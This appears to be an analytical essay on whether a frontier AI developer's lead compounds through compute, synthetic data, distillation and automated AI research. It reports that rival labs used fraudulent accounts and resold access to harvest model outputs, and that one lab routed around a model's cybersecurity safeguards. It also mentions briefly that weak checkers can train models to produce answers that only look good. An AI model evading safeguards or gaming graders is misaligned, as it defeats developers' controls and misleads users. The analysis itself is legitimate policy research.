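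A more recent article by Anthropic's chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), suggests the opposite. According to a Chinese news report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that recent growth in capability has come mostly from better algorithms, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

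The claim covers most of the models, so the largest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more.

The loss figures also show how much scores can rise without a better pretrained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o1 but scored 137 to o1's 142.5. GPT-4.5 is the top model in the last period that Mertens and colleagues studied, so their result partly reflects a test and a set of models that gave little weight to reasoning methods. Their formula for training compute also leaves out reinforcement learning.

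Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So a company's total compute can matter a great deal even if no single training run is especially large. The effect on the loop is mixed, because a rival can't copy a large training run without paying for one, but it can copy a method once it knows how the method works. As methods become more important, a lead depends more on how well the leader keeps them secret.

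### Diminishing returns to compute

Gundlach and colleagues give the most detailed argument that spending more eventually stops helping. They start from an estimate of how a model's loss, L, falls with training compute, C:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the rest, so each improvement is smaller than the last. In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, Marty and Warin (2025) describe returns to scale as steep and argue that ten times as much compute can bring a disproportionate improvement. The formula contradicts this for loss, but a small reduction in loss can sometimes bring a sudden new ability.

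Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers that both start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps its budget fixed, while the other multiplies its own by about 3.6 every year. The gap in loss between their models grows from 0.12 after one year to 0.20 after three. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years, when the richer developer is spending about 340,000 times as much.

The result depends heavily on copying, because the model gives the poorer developer every improvement in methods immediately and for free. If that developer instead benefited only from cheaper hardware, which improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the gap would peak at about 0.55 after six years and still be 0.49 after ten. Diminishing returns would eventually close the gap, but much later.

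Rivals near the frontier also increase their budgets every year. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, the reducible part of its loss stays 43% larger than the leader's. As both models improve, the difference in loss shrinks, but the follower remains ten and a half months behind.

A small gap can still matter on long tasks. Mertens and colleagues' estimate implies that if a leader succeeds 95% of the time, a rival with a tenth of the compute succeeds 90% of the time. On a task where five steps must all succeed, those rates fall to 77% and 59%. Gundlach and colleagues find that a leader's advantage lasts longer on such tasks. They warn that their model may not apply to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which go beyond imitating human text, or to contests in which a slight advantage decides who wins.

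Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models sold at a fixed low price have moved closer to the best ones, but the gap seems constant or growing for models with a fixed number of parameters.

### Whether the best-funded companies have led

OpenAI's early lead in revenue did not make it hard to catch. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT received 39% of all spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, received another 30%. Google DeepMind had 7%. Two months later, Anthropic took first place on the ECI, and by November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on LM Arena. OpenAI also spent more on compute than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic took first place again in June 2026.

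Google DeepMind has a wealthy parent company and designs its own AI chips, yet by September 2026 it had held first place for only 39 days. Meta, one of the developers with the most resources, is a stronger counterexample. It was reportedly buying hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024 and later recruited many researchers, but on 1 September 2026 its best model scored below Kimi K3, a model from a Chinese company with much worse access to chips.

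Companies can waste money and compute. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Mertens and colleagues found that one company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than 40-fold. At 14-fold growth a year, that difference equals well over a year of progress, so one poor training run can cancel out a large advantage in compute.

Large budgets do seem necessary, however. The three companies that have held first place since GPT-4 can all spend far more than most of their rivals. The need for compute may keep most companies out of first place without determining which of the others gets there.

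The loop may be getting stronger. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI says that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. This widens their advantage over smaller developers but does little to put either company ahead of the other, since both are growing quickly.

### Chips that money alone cannot buy

Rich companies can't expand faster than the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI estimates that all the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can still grow faster than the supply by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the leading developers had 40% of the world's AI compute and tripled their compute every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold,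 they would have all of it in about five years. After that, one developer could gain on another only by outbidding it for chips.

Investors have responded to the demand, and Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion. But chip production depends on a few specialised suppliers. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main kind of AI chip, according to one estimate from early 2024. When supply is short, spending extra revenue on chips mostly raises their prices, which is why hardware shortages weakened the flywheels in Sytsma's model. A company that has long-term contracts or makes its own chips is then better placed than one that only has cash.

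Between countries, the main limit is political. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer with more revenue can't buy as many as it wants. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that the controls keep China's total AI compute substantially below America's. Chinese developers have repeatedly said the shortage is a main reason they struggle to compete at the frontier. Some get around it by smuggling chips or renting compute from foreign cloud companies, but the United States could tighten the rules on both.

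Export controls can make a lead last without making it compound. They slow China by roughly the same amount whether it is three months behind or twelve, so they add to the gap without directly raising λ. They also give Chinese developers a reason to use their chips more efficiently, and the chip shortage hasn't prevented close competition. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

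Epoch AI thinks the compute gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building very large data centres, while China needs time to expand its own chip production. After that, the outcome is much less certain, because China could eventually make enough chips that supply no longer limits its compute.

### How far revenue can extend a lead

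Being ahead brings in more money, but a leading company's compute depends only loosely on its revenue while investors are willing to fund its rivals. More compute speeds up research, but a company's lead in months keeps growing only if its compute becomes an ever larger multiple of its rivals' compute. Rivals can make up for some of the compute they lack by copying methods, and American rivals can also raise capital to buy more.

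The loop between revenue and compute therefore probably keeps a small group of companies ahead of everyone else, without making any one company's lead compound. That could change if one developer became profitable enough to pay for its own growth and investors stopped supporting the others. A fall in AI investment could have this effect even without a technical breakthrough, since it would hurt the developers that depend most on outside money.

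The American lead over China is more secure, because a Chinese company can't fix a chip shortage by raising more money. But the American advantage in chips comes mostly from policy and existing chip suppliers, so American companies would have it even if their models earned no more than Chinese ones.

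## Whether model-made training data keeps the leader ahead

A developer can also use its current model to make training data, called synthetic data, for the next one. The model attempts a large number of tasks, many times each. A checker, such as a program that runs tests on code, keeps the attempts that succeed, and the developer trains the next model on them. That model succeeds more often, so it can produce useful answers to harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. Reinforcement learning is a similar loop that adjusts the model after each batch of attempts to make successful ones more likely.

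DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes both methods. DeepSeek raised an experimental model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 16% to 71% through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without any human-written solutions. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek had a partly trained version write solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then added 200,000 examples of other kinds and trained its base model on the combined set.

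### Why a better model makes more useful data

Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, the follower's gets it right 80% of the time, and an answer is useful only if every step is right. The table shows how many correct answers each model would produce in 1,000 attempts.

| Steps in the task | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 800 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 349 | 107 | 3.2 |
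| 30 | 42 | 1.2 | 34 |

The leader has almost no advantage as a source of training data on one-step tasks, but on 30-step tasks the follower would need 34 times as many attempts as the leader to collect the same number of correct answers. The leader's answers would also cover more of the 30-step tasks. With 100 attempts at each, the leader would solve 99% of them at least once, and the follower 12%.

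This assumes a perfect checker. If the checker also accepted 2% of failed attempts, about 31% of the leader's accepted answers to 30-step tasks would be wrong, compared with 94% of the follower's. The loop is therefore strongest in programming and mathematics, where tests or proof-checking software make few mistakes. For a business plan or legal advice, the checker is usually a person or another model, and a developer with a weak checker may train its model to write answers that only look good.

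The leader also needs a supply of tasks that its model solves only some of the time, because reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail results depends on variation between attempts. If the model solves a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 99%, and zero when the model always fails. As the model improves, old tasks stop being useful, and the developer has to find harder ones.

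Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a related limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but when both versions had many attempts, the original models solved more problems. The training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The study used open models and fairly small training runs, so the limit may be weaker for frontier models.

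Even a strong loop may not lengthen a lead measured in months. A follower that runs the same loop with the same methods and as much compute goes through the same stages as the leader, only later, so the lag stays the same even if progress speeds up and the capability gap widens. The lead in months grows only if the leader puts more compute into the loop than the follower does or keeps a better way of running it secret.

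### Whether models degrade when they train on their own output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known reason to expect the loop to fail. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

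When each model trains on the previous one's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact (0.999^1000), and a model that never saw it cannot pass it on. Errors also build up, because each model learns the previous one's mistakes as if they were real data. In experiments, however, models got only slightly worse when 10% of the original text was kept in every generation.

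A reply by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers add synthetic data to what they already have and don't throw the real data away. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data every time makes the error after n rounds n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, each round's new errors make up a shrinking share of the total, and the error grows only to

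1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times its first value. After ten rounds, this is 1.55 instead of 10, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Experiments with small language models gave similar results.

In the 2025 paper *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. Models trained on one-third web text rephrased by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on textbook-style passages that a model had invented gave worse results, some of which matched the predictions of model collapse.

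They also found that models much larger than 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better pretraining data. A leader's better model may therefore have little advantage at rewriting ordinary text, but it does have one on hard tasks that weaker models usually fail.

By 2026, developers were using synthetic data heavily, and their models were still improving. Kaplan lists it among the main uses of compute at Anthropic. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, trained its Inkling model partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The risk of model collapse is a good reason to check synthetic data and keep real data, but it hasn't stopped developers from using models' output to train better models.

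### How a model on sale trains its rivals

Customers can use a model's answers as training data too, which Toner (2026) calls distillation in testimony to the US Senate. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term originally referred only to training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible answer. Companies now usually train on the text alone.

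DeepSeek tested this by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. Epoch AI compares four of the resulting models with R1. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
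| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That version scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. Training the smaller model on a stronger model's outputs was cheaper and more effective than having it learn from its own attempts.

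How much compute distillation saves depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI finds that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Evidence on broader ability is more limited. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Based on this evidence, Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold.

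Small models keep much less of the teacher's ability. The smallest Qwen model did well on MATH, but it lost most of R1's ability on AIME and scored only nine points above random guessing on GPQA. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. A distilled model may also do well on the benchmarks its developer had in mind and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do badly on tests that require a lot of knowledge. According to an April 2026 White House memo reported by ASIS International, distilled models can appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

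Training on copied answers is also unlikely to be enough for long tasks in many settings. Followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own mistakes, and they have to build the practice tasks and pay for the compute. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes data from frontier models as an efficient way to get a reasoning model started, but not as the main reason for Chinese progress.

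### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

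In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company in its February and September reports.

| Company | February report | September report | Period in September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
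| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

These are minimum figures for different periods, and they come from a company that competes with those it accuses. But even the February figures are large for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from its exchanges, and about 4 billion were enough to distil R1.

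The follower can use the leader's model for every part of the synthetic-data loop. Anthropic's two reports describe DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Zhipu using it to write tasks, solve them and filter training data. Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' requests and gave them to Claude to get better answers to train on. A developer with a weaker model but many users can therefore pair its users' requests with answers from the leader's model.

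In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further than Anthropic and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later versions.

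The agencies also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. White House officials had made a similar accusation in July. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The timing is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5. It doesn't rule out a last round of training on Fable 5 data, because that takes much less time than training a whole model and Fable 5 had first appeared on 9 June. The reply also doesn't address earlier Claude models.

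In September, China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation is indeed common, and American developers distil their own models. The dispute is mostly about fraudulent accounts and breaches of the terms of service. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

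### What developers have done to stop distillation

Since February, Anthropic has strengthened the classifiers that detect distillation, banned networks of accounts and begun to require some customers to prove their identity. Claude also shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its outputs less useful for training. The American agencies recommend that developers share information about suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers sent to them.

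Banning accounts doesn't remove data that others have already saved. Anthropic believes that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax secretly set up its own service to resell access to American models. One developer's defences can also lead a company to collect training data from other models instead. When Zhipu wanted training data on cybersecurity, it gave up on Fable 5 because of that model's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Protecting a shared lead therefore depends on the least protected model that is good enough to learn from.

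Strong open-weight models make distillation even harder to stop. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to increasingly use these models as teachers, so they won't need Claude or GPT. Training data can also flow from China to the United States. Inkling is an example of an American company learning from a Chinese model.

### How much the leak shortens the American lead

We can convert Epoch AI's estimate into months using Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that effective compute grows 14-fold a year. If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, it saves the follower about five months (ln 3 / ln 14 ≈ 0.42 years), and if the factor is five, about seven months. The effect on the lead would be smaller if followers who lost access to this data could partly replace it by other means.

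Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in its chip export controls. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. If both countries had equally good methods and there were no distillation, that advantage would produce a lead of about 11 months. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but a 24-month lead would probably require Chinese methods to fall behind as well.

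So far, tighter access hasn't produced a longer lead. The Chinese lag on the ECI fell from 229 days in December 2025 to 133 days in July 2026. The defences may have failed, since Anthropic counted far more exchanges later in the year, or distillation may never have been the main reason for Chinese progress. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which otherwise raises strong concerns about distillation, warns that benchmark scores alone cannot separate its effects from those of China's own engineering.

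Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to K3. Moonshot reports that changes to the model's design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would be worth about four months on the same conversion. That is nearly as much as a threefold saving from distillation, although Moonshot's refined training data could include some distilled data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be only a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have their own data.

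Distillation probably shortens the American lead by some months, but the lead also depends heavily on chips and engineering. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development seems too strong, because K3 would still have needed an efficient design and a lot of its own training.

### Private models and models on sale

A better model brings its developer more useful data, especially on long tasks with checkable answers. More data still speeds up progress, as long as the developer can find new tasks and check the results. Whether rivals can get the data another way depends mainly on who can use the model.

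Suppose a follower working alone would be ten months behind, but can use distillation to copy most of a new model's ability within four months of its release. If the leader releases each model immediately, the lag is four months. If the leader first uses each model privately for three months, the lag is seven months. If it waits six months or more, the lag is ten months, because copying is no faster than the follower's own work. Secrecy can therefore restore a lead that distillation was shortening, but it can't make that lead compound unless the private model also speeds up the leader's progress relative to the follower's.

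Real cases partly fit this. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. The distillation campaigns in its September report all targeted models on general sale. Followers therefore benefit most when the leader sells a model widely. Keeping the model private favours the leader, but it loses the revenue from those sales.

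A leader that keeps its best model private can still lose some of its advantage, because followers can train on data from another company's public model or from an open-weight model a few months behind. The loop would strongly favour one company only if its private model were well ahead of every model its rivals could use. The same condition applies between countries, but for the United States to benefit, every leading American developer would have to restrict access, including those that are behind and have more to gain from sales.

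## Whether automated AI research keeps the leader ahead

A developer can also use its best model to do AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for better training methods. If this research produces a better model, that model can do more of the next round of research. The full version of this loop, in which AI systems design and build their successors without human help, is called recursive self-improvement, and no developer has reached it.

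The argument that this loop makes a lead compound depends on four premises: better models speed up research, the speed-up grows as the models improve, harder problems and scarce compute don't cancel it, and rivals don't get the same help at the same time. If any of these is false, the leader may still progress faster than before, but its lead need not compound.

### How much AI already speeds up research

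By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the eightfold and fourfold figures both overstate the real gain.

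OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Researchers still had to step in at least once in over half of the cases where agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The main objection is that code and agent hours measure activity, and research also includes work that AI hasn't sped up. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by

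1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If AI makes the work it helps with 8 times faster, research overall goes 3.3 times faster when AI helps with 80% of the work and 1.8 times faster when it helps with half. Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Anthropic has already seen an example, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eightfold code output still implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code is as good and concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

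METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models themselves improve. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled, this means AI has multiplied it by about 1.7. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions.

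Reasoning models are another possible cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, not to automated research. However, METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so the arrival of these models can't easily explain a further doubling.

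A doubling was also more than Anthropic had expected from AI assistance at this stage. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. If a 40-fold gain doubles progress and the relationship is a simple power law, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. Redwood Research, however, expected a 40-fold gain to do much more than double progress. METR's result fits Redwood's view better, unless staff productivity rose enormously over the summer.

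Faster research at Anthropic is still not evidence of a growing lead. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both been gaining 14 ECI points a year and only Anthropic had then doubled its pace, Anthropic would have gained 14 points on OpenAI in a year. In October 2025 Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and a year later the two were tied. Anthropic may have sped up somewhat more, but OpenAI must have sped up too. When METR included all developers' models, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

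### Whether the speed-up keeps growing

A lead compounds only if each improvement in the leader's models speeds up its research further. Models have improved quickly at some tasks. Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

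Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic asked Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. OpenAI finds that high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents do.

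The work that still requires people could limit the speed-up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which still require people. A more efficient AI does its existing tasks with fewer resources, while a more capable one takes over tasks from people. If people must do 20% of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, research can never run more than five times as fast as before, however efficient AI becomes. Reducing the human share to 5% raises the limit to 20 times. So the speed-up can keep growing only if AI keeps taking over new kinds of work, including work that requires judgment, which AI is worst at.

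A speed-up that happens only once has a limited effect on a lead. Suppose research becomes four times as fast for any developer whose model reaches a certain level, and the leader is three months ahead. In the three months before the follower reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in a year at the old pace. The follower then speeds up and makes the same progress in three months, so it is still three months behind. The capability gap is four times as large as before, but it stopped growing when the follower sped up.

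The capability gap between the leader and a rival widens if AI keeps speeding up research by a growing amount. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models research speed as depending on the current model's ability and the square root of research compute. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. By then, each unit of compute does research ten times as fast, and the developer has eight times as much compute. A rival on the same path stays six months behind throughout, but the capability gap grows from about 10% of the distance between the scenario's start and end levels after six months to 20% after 12 and 71% after 18. These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, not on measurements.

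Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration from METR's results would give superintelligence within a year. But a year of faster progress is a short record to extrapolate from, and AISI's *Technical primer* warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

### Harder ideas and scarce compute

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI could improve quickly enough to overcome this without more chips. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

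Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do on the same chips. The total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, while research runs twice as fast after each one. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If the first takes six months and r is 1.5, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress slows despite full automation. The dividing line is r = 1. Eth and Davidson conclude from past research on AI algorithms that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate.

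This calculation assumes that AI labour is enough, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily AI developers can replace compute with research labour. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and AI then provides ten times as much labour while compute stays fixed.

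| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research output after a tenfold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| Close to 0 | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu's main model puts labour and compute among the strong substitutes, near the top of the table. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ, the elasticity of substitution, falls to about zero. These results have opposite implications, and the data are limited. The study is therefore more useful for showing that the answer depends on how experiment size is treated than for settling whether labour can substitute for compute.

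Eth and Davidson suggest ways around the bottleneck. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for each experiment and training run, so the same chips could run more of them. This helps most if small experiments predict the results of large ones, because a method that works only at full scale still needs a full-scale test.

Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the view that acceleration will continue, but it doesn't settle the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration so far. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed number of chips. At OpenAI, experiments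 per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025 and expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

Automation would favor companies with more compute if compute is scarce. If σ is near zero, a model that any company could use would mostly help those with enough chips to test its ideas. Even if σ is higher, companies need compute to run the AI researchers. Epoch AI argues that the richest companies can run more of the best models than their rivals, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

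### RAND's estimate of the effect on a lead

Sytsma's model of two economic blocs includes an estimate of how much automated research could add to a lead. Recent improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling compute every six months, which is a growth rate of ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 a year. From Eth and Davidson's work, Sytsma takes a range of three to six for how many times faster automation could make software progress, and uses four. That adds three times the old rate. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after rivals have copied or shared the rest:

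0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year

Sytsma rounds this to 0.5 and uses it as the upper limit of λx, the rate at which a technology gap feeds its own growth.

The least certain part of the estimate is the assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed to itself. This is equivalent to the leader's software improving at 4 times the old rate and the follower's at 3.25 times. If rivals get the whole speed-up, both improve at 4 times the old rate and the result is zero. If they get none of it, the result is 2.1. Sytsma cites evidence for the half but none for the quarter, so the estimate mostly reflects an assumption about how well the leader can keep rivals from getting the same speed-up.

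Sytsma also puts the result in the wrong term of the model. The sum is a difference between two growth rates and doesn't depend on the size of the existing gap, so it adds a constant amount to the gap each year. The model multiplies λx by the gap, so the constant belongs instead in φ, the head-start term, which cannot make a lead compound. The table shows the difference this makes for a leader that starts 11% ahead, a gap of 0.1 in log units.

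| Years | Leader's advantage if 0.525 is added to the gap each year | Leader's advantage if the gap grows at a rate of 0.525 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 15 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 210 times | 190 million times |

The constant version widens the gap more at first. However, if the follower also closed 15% of the gap each year, the gap in the constant version would level off at 0.525 / 0.15 = 3.5, a 33-fold advantage. In the proportional version, the gap would still compound at 0.375 a year.

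The proportional version is right only if a larger lead brings a larger speed-up. Under Sytsma's other assumptions, the leader's automation multiplier before any sharing would have to exceed the follower's by 3 if the leader had 2.7 times the follower's technology (a gap of 1), and by 6 if it had 7.4 times (a gap of 2). One permanent fourfold speed-up doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't grow with the lead.

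METR's results allow a rough check that doesn't have this problem. If the lag in months stays the same, the capability gap grows in proportion to the speed of progress. AI multiplied Anthropic's speed by about 1.7 between two periods whose midpoints are 16 months apart, which works out to growth of about 0.4 a year. At that rate, the capability gap would double in under two years. The 1.4-times estimate for all developers gives growth of about 0.2 a year. Both rates are below Sytsma's upper limit but still large enough to matter. They are based on benchmark scores, not economic productivity, and would fall to zero if the speed-up stopped growing.

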